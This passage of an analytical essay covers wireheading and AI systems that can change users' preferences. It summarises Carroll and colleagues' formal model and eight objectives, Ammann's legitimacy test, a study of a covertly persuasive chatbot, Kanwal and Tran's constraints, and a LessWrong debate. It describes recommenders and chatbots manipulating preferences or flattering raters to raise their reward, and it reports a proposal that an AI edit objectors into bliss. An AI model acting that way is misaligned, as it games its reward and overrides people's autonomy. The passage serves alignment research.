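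This is a more serious problem for the evolutionary reply than the sceptic's objection. Competition of this kind would remove wireheads who spent their time enjoying themselves, but it would remove poets and attentive friends for the same reason, so it can't show what is wrong with wireheading in particular.

Bostrom thinks there are only two ways to prevent such an outcome if the world is heading towards it. The first is to stop the fitter, joyless types from arising, which is impractical because some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure. The second is to change what makes a type fit, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic ways of life. But a single country couldn't do this for long if it had rivals. Suppose it protects leisure and so its economy grows by 2 per cent a year, while an equally large rival doesn't and grows by 3 per cent.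 The rival will be 2.7 times as large after a century and about 130 times as large after five. Bostrom concludes that only a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level, could control evolution. It could be a democratic world government, a very powerful machine or even a moral code that everyone enforced.

A singleton would also remove the competitive pressure that was supposed to eliminate wireheads. With no outside competitors, it could support wireheads as easily as poets. An AI powerful enough to satisfy everyone's desires might well be a singleton. If so, the evolutionary reply fails in the situation the sceptic was asking about, and whether people become wireheads depends on the AI's goals.

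Bostrom argues only that we have no good reason to trust that evolution will lead somewhere better. He doesn't predict either of his two futures, and he warns that a singleton could become a permanent worldwide tyranny.

### Too much pleasure

The opposite danger is that people enjoy themselves so much that they neglect everything else. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, suggest that this might shrink a population if people had fewer children, stopped looking after their health or died of overdoses. Turchin and Denkenberger are most concerned about methods that spread as knowledge, such as instructions for adapting a common brain implant, because police can't intercept knowledge as they can a shipment of heroin. A method would be especially dangerous if its users wanted to share it and its harms took a long time to appear.

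Turchin and Denkenberger think natural selection would probably counteract wireheading in the long run. People differ in how easily they become addicted, and most never try opiates, although they know about them and could get them. Some minds might also come to rely more on rules than on rewards. But Turchin and Denkenberger worry that there might not be enough time. In 2018, they thought methods of brain stimulation could multiply within 10 to 30 years, which is about one generation. In the worked example above, the resistant minority needed 23 generations to match the majority in number.

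Societies can adapt faster than genes, through laws, customs and stigma. Turchin and Denkenberger give the example of France, which has lived with wine for centuries. They also see some protection in the fact that most people would rather pursue many pleasures than press one button. They consider it very unlikely that wireheading alone would cause human extinction, because it's hard to imagine everyone doing the same thing at once, but they think it could contribute to a collapse with other causes.

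Their argument gives a practical reason to avoid some kinds of wireheading, but not all. They think a mild version might be good for people if it left them sociable, healthy and able to plan, and give coffee as an example. As in the sceptic's version, the objection is to the damage, so it no longer applies if someone finds a way to prevent the damage.

### What lasts and what is worth wanting

What would persist, what we want, and what is worth wanting are different things, though they are easy to confuse. The Hutterites, a religious community in North America, averaged about nine children per woman in the mid-twentieth century. If that continued, their way of life would spread, but this gives nobody else a reason to want it. Many people want contraception, although it reduces their fitness. Many smokers want cigarettes and know that wanting them doesn't make them worth wanting.

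Tomasik rejects the idea that on full reflection we would want to copy our genes. He finds it disturbing, and he doesn't care about copying his genes at all. The argument for it is that each step from reflexes to complex beliefs has helped animals to pursue fitness more effectively, so if our desires roughly track fitness, perhaps an idealised version of them would track it perfectly. But a desire can have an evolutionary cause without being a desire for fitness. Marta loves her brother for himself, even if she does so because siblings share genes.

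Still, the history of a judgement can give us a reason to doubt it. Dale and Saad (2024) give an example in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that somebody gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by luck, but you no longer have any good reason to hold it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, we likewise aren't justified in holding some of our values, because they were shaped by natural selection, which doesn't track the truth about what is valuable.

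Nozick thought that contact with reality matters whether or not we desire it. A critic can reply that people who preferred comforting illusions to facts about predators, food and rivals would have left fewer descendants. We would therefore feel that contact with reality matters in itself even if it matters only for its effects. Roger Crisp gives an evolutionary explanation of this kind, and Silverstein gives a similar one based on learning within a single life.

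But our preference for pleasure has a similar origin. Animals that enjoyed food and sex and sought them out left more descendants than animals that didn't. So we would be strongly attached to pleasure whether or not it was good. If this kind of origin discredits the preference for reality, it seems to discredit the preference for pleasure too, and with it the case for entering the machine.

Hedonists can argue that pleasure is a special case. In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, Sinhababu argues that we learn that pleasure is good by attending to what it feels like, and that this kind of introspection is reliable. On his view, we can know this even though selection may have shaped which things please us, such as sugar. We can't check the value of reality in the same way, because life in Nozick's experience machine would feel just as real.

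Even if introspection shows that pleasure is good, it can't show that nothing else is. To reach hedonism, Sinhababu also needs a reason to distrust our other judgements of value, and an evolutionary explanation of one of them gives only part of that reason.

Evolutionary debunking arguments have less force against desire satisfactionism, on which a person's good depends on what that person wants, than against Nozick's view that reality is valuable regardless of our desires or the hedonist's parallel view about pleasure. Dale and Saad compare desire satisfactionism to etiquette. Nobody tries to refute a rule of etiquette by tracing its history, because people's attitudes settle what the rules are. Similarly, if reality matters to Marta's well-being because she wants contact with it, the origin of that desire doesn't make it a mistake. The pill that made Kate wish for a red tree gave her only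 a desire, which can't be false in the way that the belief produced by the baobab pill could be.

Desire satisfactionists aren't completely safe, according to Dale and Saad. Some of them count only idealised desires, the ones a person would have if fully informed, including about evolution. Marta might lose interest in reality if she learned why her ancestors cared about it. Or she might react as Yudkowsky does at the end of his essay, where he asks "So what?" after admitting that our taste for novelty and complexity also came from evolution.

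An argument broad enough to discredit both preferences may also discredit all our other values, in which case it would give nobody a reason to enter the machine or do anything else. Dale and Saad think such sweeping arguments are probably the least plausible, but that even a bad argument could matter if an AI accepted it. They expect capable systems to come across these arguments whatever their designers do, and they see risks both in training a system to ignore them and in training it to act on them. An AI that had learned from people to value their contact with reality might decide that this value was only a relic of natural selection and start offering to put everyone in the machine.

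## An AI that can change its user's preferences: eight objectives compared

An AI that recommends videos can gradually change what its users want, and it has an incentive to do so if some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this situation mathematically and compares eight goals that designers might give such a system.

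"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" begins with the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any unhealthy food she asks for later. Later, she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. The assistant has to follow one request or the other. If its training has taught it that soothing Alice's worries about her health leaves her more satisfied than encouraging her to eat well, it soothes her. She then eats what she likes without guilt and ends up truly satisfied, though the Alice who made the first request might have been horrified.

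Developers usually avoid this problem by assuming that preferences stay the same. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) criticizes developers more broadly for training AI as if the world were fixed, although people and institutions adapt to the AI once it is in use.

### A person with more than one reward function

The usual model of an AI making decisions is a Markov decision process. At each step *t*, the world is in some state sₜ and the AI takes an action aₜ. The next state depends on both, and a reward function assigns the step a numerical reward. The AI looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total reward over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon.

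Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, to the model. It includes whatever affects how the person judges the AI's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the state of the world. The full model has five parts: the possible world states S, the possible cognitive states Θ, the actions A, the reward functions R_θ, and a rule T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) that gives the probability of the next world state and cognitive state, given the current ones and the AI's action.

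One event can now have several scores, one from each reward function the person could come to have. If some policy is best by all of these functions, the AI can follow it. If there is no such policy, Carroll and colleagues call the situation *normatively ambiguous*, and someone has to decide which functions' scores count.

Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the sequence of cognitive states the person would have gone through had the AI done nothing. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that is best by that objective influences the person. The definition is deliberately broad enough to include side effects, so the AI doesn't have to be aiming at any change in the person. It also assumes that "doing nothing" is well defined, which is awkward for a recommender that has to show people something. In one example,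 they treat ordinary news as the default and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob's AI can either show him conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. How Bob scores these actions depends on which state he is in.

| Who is judging | Conspiracy content | Nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | −100 | +10 |
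| Influenced Bob | +100 | −100 |

Each Bob applies his scores to his whole life. Natural Bob wouldn't want the AI to show him conspiracy theories even if he became a conspiracy theorist, and influenced Bob would want it to keep showing them even if he lost interest.

One intuitive objective scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. The first exposure scores −100, because natural Bob is judging it, and every later one scores +100. The total is 0 after two steps and +100 after three. Doing nothing scores 10 a step, for totals of 20 and 30. So an AI that plans three or more steps ahead will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way.

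| Over three steps | Natural Bob's scores | Influenced Bob's scores | Scores of whichever Bob is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy content every time | −300 | +300 | +100 |
| Nothing | +30 | −300 | +30 |

The last column shows what follows from the sceptic's claim that it makes no difference whether an AI satisfies our desires or changes them to fit the world. An AI that adds up Bob's scores as they come in counts a rise in them the same whether the videos improved or Bob changed.

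Whether the AI has wireheaded Bob depends on what his ratings are for. If the company that built the AI collects them to find out whether its service is good for him, the AI has tampered with the measuring instrument, as it would by putting a dome over a barometer. This is true even though nobody has forged the ratings and Bob really does want what he is getting by the third step. If the company only wanted high ratings, the AI has achieved its goal.

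A defender of this objective might say that if becoming a conspiracy theorist would really be so bad, natural Bob should have given the first exposure a score low enough to outweigh all the pleasure that follows. Carroll and colleagues answer that influenced Bob could then raise his own scores, natural Bob could lower his again, and so on without end. Adding the scores also assumes that 100 points from one Bob are worth the same as 100 points from the other, which many philosophers and economists dispute.

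Another of the paper's examples has the same problem, even though the two selves agree. A person in state θ₀ gives 5 points to being left alone and 0 to being influenced, while the same person in state θ₁ gives 25 and 20. Influence leads to θ₁, and inaction leads back to θ₀. Both selves would rather the AI did nothing. Over ten steps, though, doing nothing earns 10 × 5 = 50, while influencing the person for nine steps and then stopping earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. The AI overrules both selves because the person gives higher scores in θ₁.

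### Why a longer horizon can make influence pay

Bob's conversion costs something at first and pays off later. Theorem 1 in the paper gives conditions under which this always happens if the AI plans far enough ahead. They are fairly strict:

- The number of states is finite, each action has a certain outcome, and there are only two reward functions.
- The person starts with one of them and acquires the other only if the AI takes a particular action in a state it can reach.
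- The change is permanent.
- Some policy earns a higher average score per step after the change, by the new reward function, than any policy can earn without the change, by the old one. The gap must exceed some positive number ε.

The theorem then states that for a sufficiently long horizon, every policy that maximises the sum of the person's scores at each moment will influence the person. Bringing about the change lowers the score only once, but the gain recurs at every step afterwards. For large enough *h*, the total advantage over *h* steps therefore exceeds εh, an average of more than ε per step.

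Even a small gain can outweigh a large initial loss if it lasts long enough. Suppose a change scores −1,000 points in the step when it happens and then permanently raises the person's score from 10 to 11 a step. After H steps, the AI has −1,000 + 11(H − 1) points with the change and 10H without it, so the change gives a higher total from step 1,012 onwards. A system that interacts with someone many times a day could reach that step within a few months.

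Bob's case doesn't strictly meet the theorem's conditions, because he recovers when the AI leaves him alone, but the arithmetic is much the same. The theorem also doesn't imply that the influence is bad, since treatment that permanently cured someone's depression could meet all the conditions.

Making the AI short-sighted prevents any influence that takes longer than its horizon and removes the incentive for influence that raises its score only later, but it doesn't stop influence that raises the score immediately. In another of the paper's examples, a recommender can show a user news or clickbait. Clickbait gets a higher score now, but it makes the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later scores. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, while one that looks further ahead will mostly avoid it. Carroll and colleagues say this was one of YouTube's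 motives for exploring longer horizons. They add that longer horizons might also let a recommender discover how to form addictive habits, which take longer to create, though it isn't known whether real recommenders do this.

It can also be hard to tell how short-sighted a system is. In 2016 YouTube chose each video to maximise the time a user would spend watching in that session. The system made one choice at a time, but the watch time it predicted depended on everything the user went on to watch.

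### Derek, who wanted to be a poet

If the problem is that Bob's AI benefits from his new preferences, a simple remedy is to judge everything by the preferences he started with. Natural Bob would then be safe. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the designers recorded his preferences, the AI will keep feeding him conspiracy theories, and if he happens to start losing interest, it will draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Updating the record from time to time may not help, because Bob will say he wants to stay a conspiracy theorist as long as the AI keeps him one.

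They also imagine Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and initially endorses some unhealthy ways of thinking. A chatbot trained to satisfy his initial preferences may encourage this thinking, even if he would otherwise have come to question it.

More surprisingly, fixing the initial preferences doesn't remove the incentive to change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit about a man named Derek, who is a different Derek from the one who wanted to swim by moonlight. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it would make him happy, but he never gets around to it. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate being a poet and score his new life at −10 every step.

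If the objective is to satisfy Derek's initial preferences, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he will stop wanting it. This change in his preferences is a side effect, and the assistant gains nothing from it. The objective also ignores his later misery, however great.

Forrester's desire machine produces a person whose new desires are all met. Derek's assistant does the reverse, fulfilling his old ambition but leaving him with a new desire that it frustrates. Both cases make it hard to believe that a person's desires at one moment should decide everything that comes after.

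### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, two of which they devised. In the table, r(θ, t) is the score a person in cognitive state θ gives to what happens at step *t*. The person's state is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step *t* and θ_H at the end.

| Objective | What the AI maximises | Why it seems attractive | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σₜ r(θₜ, t) | The person living through a moment should judge it | Converts Bob if the horizon is three steps or more |
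| Final reward | Σₜ r(θ_H, t) | People judge better in hindsight | Converts Bob even with a horizon of one step |
| Initial reward | Σₜ r(θ₀, t) | The AI gains nothing from preferences that don't count | Locks in a Bob who is already converted, and makes Derek a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ if the AI does nothing) × r(θ, t) | People change anyway, so the AI should follow the course they would have taken | Makes Derek a poet, and gives up on helping people improve on that course |
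| Constrained real-time reward | Σₜ r(θₜ, t), using only policies that leave the course of θ as it would have been | The AI can serve people at each moment without influencing them | Rules out welcome influence, and often leaves little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | r(θₜ, t) for the present step only | An AI that ignores the future can't plan to change anyone | Chooses clickbait, and is less capable |
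| Privileged reward | Σₜ r(θ*, t) for one chosen state θ* | If one standpoint is correct, the AI should use it | Somebody has to choose θ*, and the AI may still lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | A policy that every θ scores at least as high as inaction, and that no other such policy improves on for one θ without lowering another's score | No version of the person ends up worse off than without the AI | Often permits only inaction |

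Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition counts here as one version of the privileged reward. It would have an AI follow what people would want if they knew more and had thought further.

The final reward gives an odd result in Derek's case. The AI's best policy is to push him into poetry and stop only at the last step, apparently because his old ambition then returns in time for him to look back with approval on years he hated.

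ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. "UD" stands for "unambiguously desirable", and an option is Pareto-efficient if no alternative is better for one party without being worse for another. In Bob's case, natural Bob scores three steps of inaction at +30. He scores a plan with even one exposure at 10 + 10 − 100 = −80 at most, so he vetoes it. Influenced Bob scores inaction at −300, but he can't veto it, because options are compared with inaction, and inaction can't be worse than itself. The objective therefore protects each possible self from being harmed by the AI, but it doesn't help a self who is badly off when the AI does nothing.

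In the examples of Bob, Derek, the clickbait and a personal trainer, ParetoUD and the constrained objective always choose the default action. They avoid the harmful influence but also forgo any benefit. A tutor or therapist who followed either rule could do little for anyone who currently disliked being taught or treated. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when inaction is the only acceptable option, designers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all.

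One counterexample shows that an objective isn't safe in every setting, but finding counterexamples to eight objectives doesn't prove that a ninth would fail. Carroll and colleagues chose small examples that expose the faults, and they conclude only that a straightforward solution may not exist. They also prove that an ordinary decision process can represent any chosen way of scoring whole histories, including changes in the person, so the mathematics could express a better objective if someone found one. They are cautiously optimistic because people help each other acceptably without having solved this problem.

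### The same numbers for Bob and Diana

Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once a nudge gets her moving, she scores nudges at +100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and won't want it.

The numbers, the actions and their effects on θ are all the same as in Bob's case. Yet many people think that the AI should leave Bob alone but may nudge Diana. If they are right, no objective that uses only these numbers can give the correct answer in both cases. This argument applies to any formula that takes only the model's states, actions, scores and probabilities as inputs, not just the eight candidates. But it depends on the judgement that the two cases differ, and someone could reasonably hold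 that a trainer who ignores Diana's wishes is being paternalistic.

One could reply that the cases differ in how Bob and Diana feel about changing, which the numbers leave out. Bob would hate to become a conspiracy theorist, while Diana, even on the couch, may want to be someone who exercises. Yu's "hidden desires" about how one's own desires change are of this sort. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions can't directly score a move from one reward function to another, and that allowing this might help capture personal autonomy, but they doubt that designers could ever collect everything relevant.

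Adding such a score would make the two cases distinguishable, but it wouldn't fix the real-time objective. Suppose natural Bob gives his own conversion an extra −1,000. Showing him conspiracy content at every step then scores −1,100 + 100(H − 1) over H steps, while inaction still scores 10H, so converting him scores higher once H reaches 14 instead of 3. A preference about being changed has to work as a limit on what the AI may do, because if it is only one more term in the sum, the rewards over a long enough horizon will outweigh it.

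### How a change comes about

Nora Ammann looks for the difference between Bob and Diana in the process that changes them. *Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) starts from the claim that human values are malleable. People usually revise some of their values over their lives, and some deliberately try to acquire new ones. The sequence that includes this post, *The Value Change Problem*, concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones. The workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* presents the same argument more briefly.

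Three people in Ammann's examples come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts until he hears what his friend hears in it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no particular view of jazz until a recommender starts showing a stream of videos about it, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed.

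Daniel, Elsa and Finley all end up liking jazz, and there is nothing wrong with that taste. They differ in how far they directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or reversed it. Daniel could have given up at any time, while the cult worked to take that ability away from Elsa. Finley falls somewhere in between. Nobody forced Finley to like jazz, but Finley didn't go looking for it either, and the recommender served its owner's commercial interests and may have encouraged compulsive viewing.

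This test avoids choosing between a person's old and new preferences, which is where the eight objectives have trouble. It also explains what is wrong with lock-in. An AI that keeps Charlie attached to his unhealthy thoughts prevents a change he would have made on his own. In Diana's case, designers can check, for example, whether she asked for the trainer and can switch it off.

A commenter pointed out that some acceptable changes don't allow for second thoughts. If it's dangerous to stop halfway across a hanging bridge, you may be glad to commit yourself before you set out. Ammann conceded that requiring legitimacy would sometimes mean missing out on good changes. The requirement would rule out a button that made everyone peaceful, unless the button preserved each person's ability to back out. Ammann still thought that giving up the requirement would risk much worse outcomes.

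The bigger difficulty is applying the test. Ammann offers self-determination as a starting point, not a complete account, and wants to try it out on parenting and education. Children don't choose to learn arithmetic and can't easily opt out of it, but few people think schools wrong them by making them care about getting sums right. The test also doesn't settle what a new, satisfied desire is worth to the person who has it. If Kate freely asked for the pill that makes her want a red tree, it would still be unclear whether the pill had done her any good.

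### Conversations that shift moral judgements

These arguments matter only if AI systems can change people's values. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, April 2026) reports an experiment on this. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated, on a nine-point scale, how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who had performed poorly. Each participant then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to subjects unrelated to morality. They rated the scenarios again straight afterwards, and 47 of them rated them again about two weeks later.

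The persuasive chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale. If someone's first rating was above five, it argued for leniency, and if the rating was below five, it argued for strictness. (For a rating of exactly five, it picked a direction at random.)

| Direction | People | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Stricter | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
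| Neutral chatbot | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues report the sizes of these changes as Cohen's *d*, which measures a difference against the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.8 is large. For leniency, *d* was 0.83 straight after the conversation and 1.05 at the follow-up. For strictness, it was 1.58 and 2.27. On the scale, people moved about half a point towards leniency and a point and a quarter towards strictness. The effect seems to have lasted the two weeks. Teng and colleagues describe it as growing over that time, but the later ratings didn't differ significantly from those taken straight after the conversation.

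The design makes the result harder to interpret because the chatbot pushed people who gave extreme ratings toward the middle, and their next rating would tend to move that way anyway. The neutral conversations are a weak check on this because ratings in that condition started close to the middle on average. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this tendency as the explanation. An experiment that sometimes pushed people away from the middle would be more convincing.

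They also conclude that participants didn't notice the attempt to persuade them, because participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This evidence is indirect, since people can notice an attempt to persuade them and still like whoever is making it. The change was also narrow, as views on how much to punish the wrongdoer moved little and inconsistently.

The chatbot may have changed these people's beliefs about particular cases rather than their values. Someone who hears a good excuse for the manager may judge the promotion less harshly by the same standards as before. Carroll and colleagues would count either as a change in θ. By Ammann's test, it matters more that the chatbot hid its purpose and would have argued the opposite if the participant had started on the other side.

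Other studies suggest that being open about the purpose may not be enough. Teng and colleagues cite recent work in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after a warning about the bias. They also cite an experiment, the reverse of Bob's story, in which conversations with GPT-4 produced a lasting drop in belief in conspiracy theories. Most people would welcome that influence, although it relies on the same ability to change people's minds.

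Teng and colleagues suggest that AI's influence may outlast the ordinary influence of other people, which they say tends to fade within about three days, but their experiment did not compare the chatbot with a human persuader. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make the more modest claim that in experiments, material written by AI can be as effective as material written by people.

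### Training on people's approval

The chatbot in Hong Kong changed people's judgements because the experimenters told it to. Carroll and colleagues were concerned with systems that might learn to do so unprompted because of how developers train them. In 2024, they argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for training chatbots, resembles the final-reward objective. People compare a model's answers after reading them, and training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely. Training therefore rewards anything that improves the rater's final verdict. Without special precautions, a model may learn to win people over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

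Research from 2023 found that language models were sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear, and work from 2021 discussed clickbait in recommenders. Carroll and colleagues describe both as consistent with their analysis. This evidence is suggestive, but sycophancy also has a simpler explanation. If raters already like it when a model agrees with them, the model can earn higher scores by agreeing, without changing anyone's preferences. A flattering answer that persuades a rater it is correct has changed the rater's evidence, like the forged letter to Marta. These findings don't show the more troubling effect, which would be a model making people want flattery more than they did before. They also describe models from several years ago, so they are a poor guide to how often current models behave this way.

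The incentive is easier to see in recommenders that use clicks as their reward, because each score depends on what the user prefers at that moment, much as it does for Bob's AI. Experiments on Facebook have found effects on large numbers of people. In one, on 689,003 users, changing what people saw in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed in their own posts. In a later one, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Neither experiment shows that an algorithm changed anyone in order to raise its score.

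### Governing how preferences form

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, assume that AI will shape what people want whatever its designers do, and propose limits on how. They cite both of the Facebook experiments. They divide preferences into four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of someone's identity, and abstract values. They also separately track what the person believes and how the system presents its options, which Carroll and colleagues treat as part of θ or the AI's actions. Designers and institutions control the presentation.

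They propose an AI that would estimate what makes a person's life go well and try to improve that life, but only by means that satisfy five constraints.

| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The AI may not create too much conflict between the layers of a person's preferences |
| Reflective endorsement | The person must not look back on what happened with too much dissatisfaction |
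| Bounded influence | Preferences may not move too far or too fast from where they would have been under some baseline policy |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape the person's preferences must not be expected to grow |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the AI is of what someone wants, the more it must keep that person's options open |

Because these are limits rather than terms in a sum, gains over a long horizon can't outweigh them. That is an advantage over the real-time objective and the extra −1,000 for Bob's conversion. Kanwal and Tran also think ParetoUD is too cautious to be useful and that some influence on preferences is natural and acceptable.

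The proposal's appeal to reflective endorsement doesn't protect Bob, because it relies on his final preferences, and a converted Bob is delighted with how things turned out. The final-reward objective has the same weakness. Inner coherence may not protect him either, since a committed conspiracy theorist's wants and values can fit together well. Epistemic integrity protects him better, provided that the theories are false and the AI has reliable evidence of this. But it wouldn't help if the AI had instead turned Bob into an obsessive gambler who knew the odds.

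The main safeguard is therefore bounded influence. At each step, the AI measures the distance between the person's expected preferences under its policy and under the baseline. This distance may not exceed a limit δ at any step, and the total over all steps may not exceed a budget B. A low enough δ would prevent Bob's sudden conversion.

This formula has some awkward consequences. It adds up the distances for as long as a change lasts, so a permanent shift of size 1 uses up a budget of 10 after ten steps, just as a shift of size 5 does after two. If Daniel discovered jazz only because an AI helped him, his new taste would keep using up the budget for as long as he had it. And because the formula compares *expected* preferences, it can miss large changes that cancel out. An AI that tossed a coin to decide whether to make Bob a fanatic of the left or of the right might leave his expected politics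 unchanged. Comparing the whole range of outcomes would detect these changes.

Kanwal and Tran present their formulas as a sketch and acknowledge that much remains unsettled. An AI can't observe preferences or beliefs directly, so it would have to infer them from what people do and say, and asking people what they want can affect the answer. Nobody yet has a good way to predict how months of interaction will change someone. When many people use a system, they also influence one another, so limits set for each person separately may not be enough.

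Choosing a baseline is the hardest of these problems. Comparing the AI with no intervention makes sense for preventing manipulation, but Kanwal and Tran concede that it is a poor standard when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. Helping a gambler may require a large change in what he wants, and a budget tight enough to stop a casino's app from hooking him could also stop a counselling app from helping him quit. For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the AI with a human tutor instead. Somebody has to decide which comparison suits each case, which requires a view about which changes would be improvements.

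## Candidate targets for a powerful AI: permanent bliss, present values or idealised values

The limits that Kanwal and Tran would place on an AI work only if someone can say which changes in people's preferences are improvements. One simple answer is that any change that makes people happier is an improvement. In 2010 a LessWrong contributor took this answer to its extreme, arguing that a benevolent AI should put everyone into permanent bliss, and that if some people object, the AI can edit their preferences until they want it. This post set off Wei Dai and Kaj Sotala's argument about wireheading.

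The main alternatives to permanent bliss are to have the AI serve the values people hold before it starts to act, or the values they would hold after ideal reflection. For every such target, we must ask whether the AI could meet it by altering people's desires, falsifying evidence or stopping all further change, and who decides which changes count as improvements.

### Bliss for everyone, including those who refuse

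The contributor names three things that can give life meaning: exploring the world's complexity, creating more of it, and pleasure. People enjoy exploring and creating, and the contributor thinks this enjoyment is all that makes them worthwhile. An AI that could rewire brains could supply the enjoyment without the exploring. A utilitarian who wants the greatest total enjoyment should therefore want the AI to support as many beings as it can and keep each as happy as possible, using the fewest resources. The contributor thinks the way to do this is to stimulate the brain directly.

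On this account, our distaste for permanent bliss made sense when people who gave up exploring and creating would suffer for it. Once an AI looks after us, pleasure no longer carries that danger, and the contributor sees little difference between the result and the Christian heaven. People who object would need an environment to play in, which would use resources that could keep more beings in bliss, so the AI should change what they want.

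Some made-up numbers show where this leads. Suppose the AI has 1,000 units of resources.

| Use of the resources | Cost of each being | Enjoyment of each | Number of beings | Total enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with a world to explore | 100 | 60 | 10 | 600 |
| People in permanent bliss | 10 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| The smallest minds that can feel bliss | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

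The best option contains no people. A commenter asked why such an AI would bother with humans, whose brains have so much circuitry for being unhappy. Someone else accepted this, and replied that if humans are an inefficient way to generate utility, they should go. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, likewise expect that an all-powerful machine following hedonistic utilitarianism would fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating one supremely pleasant experience. (If the machine maximised average enjoyment instead of the total, a single ecstatic being would do.)

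So the argument doesn't support putting *us* in heaven. It also assumes that creating a happy being is as good as making an existing person happy, which many people who care about happiness deny.

### What the replies establish

One defender of bliss argued in the comments that you know you value discovery only because your brain says "yay" when you think about it. If everything we value comes down to this "yay", the defender asked, why shouldn't we make the brain say it as often as possible? A critic replied that the brain doesn't say "yay" to the prospect of being made to do that. Another critic said that if they were about to fall off a cliff, they would want someone to pull them back, not make them believe they were safe as they fell.

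The second critic then conceded that they would accept wireheading in a world where nothing they did could matter, because everything worth doing would get done at least as well without them. A very capable AI might create such a world. It could cure Marta's brother whether or not she was in bliss, so her desire for his recovery would give her no reason to stay out of it. Any remaining reasons would have to come from desires that are partly about herself, such as wanting to be the one who sits with him.

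Editing the objectors' preferences is harder to defend. One commenter reasoned that an AI would find no objective difference between your values and others you could have, so it might as well modify you as modify the universe. The reply was that if anything is as good as anything else, the AI has no reason to change anyone's values either.

A hedonist can avoid this reply by saying that bliss is better than the alternatives, but then the editing adds very little. An objector in bliss already feels wonderful, so the AI needs to remove the objection only if it spoils the mood. For someone who thinks satisfied desires are what matters, the editing is what makes the outcome good, and the pleasure adds nothing. The original proposal sounds stronger than it is because it draws on both theories without adopting either.

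Some of the critics' replies were weak too. One critic joked about not wanting to be "a really big integer", meaning that a mind in permanent bliss amounts to a counter showing a high score. Wei Dai replied that a mind in permanent agony would then be a counter showing a very negative score, and anyone who thought both were mere numbers should be indifferent between them. The critic was not indifferent, and eventually gave up the comparison. The pleasure in a life of bliss seems to be worth something, even though such a life may lack a great deal.

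Another commenter objected that bliss might be a local maximum, a state better than anything near it but worse than something further away. People who wire themselves up permanently will never find out whether a better state exists. This objection should trouble even a hedonist, and it fits Wei Dai's view that we don't yet understand pleasure, fun or preference well enough to decide. It counts against making the change permanent, but doesn't settle whether to make it at all.

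### Happiness that still responds to the world

The philosopher David Pearce wants to abolish suffering, but he thinks experiments in which rats press a lever to stimulate their own brains have misled people about what this would involve. In *Wirehead Hedonism*, he proposes using genetic engineering to give people lifelong well-being that still varies. Feeling worse signals to an animal that something has gone wrong, and Pearce thinks differences between degrees of happiness could provide this signal without any misery.

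Suppose Marta's mood is +5 on an ordinary day and drops to −5 when she hears that her brother is ill. If engineers raised the whole scale by 20, her mood would drop from +25 to +15. The news would still lower it by 10 points, and she might still phone her brother. In permanent bliss, the news would make no difference. People who think grief is the fitting response to a brother's illness will still object to raising the scale, since at +15 she would be happier than she now is on a good day.

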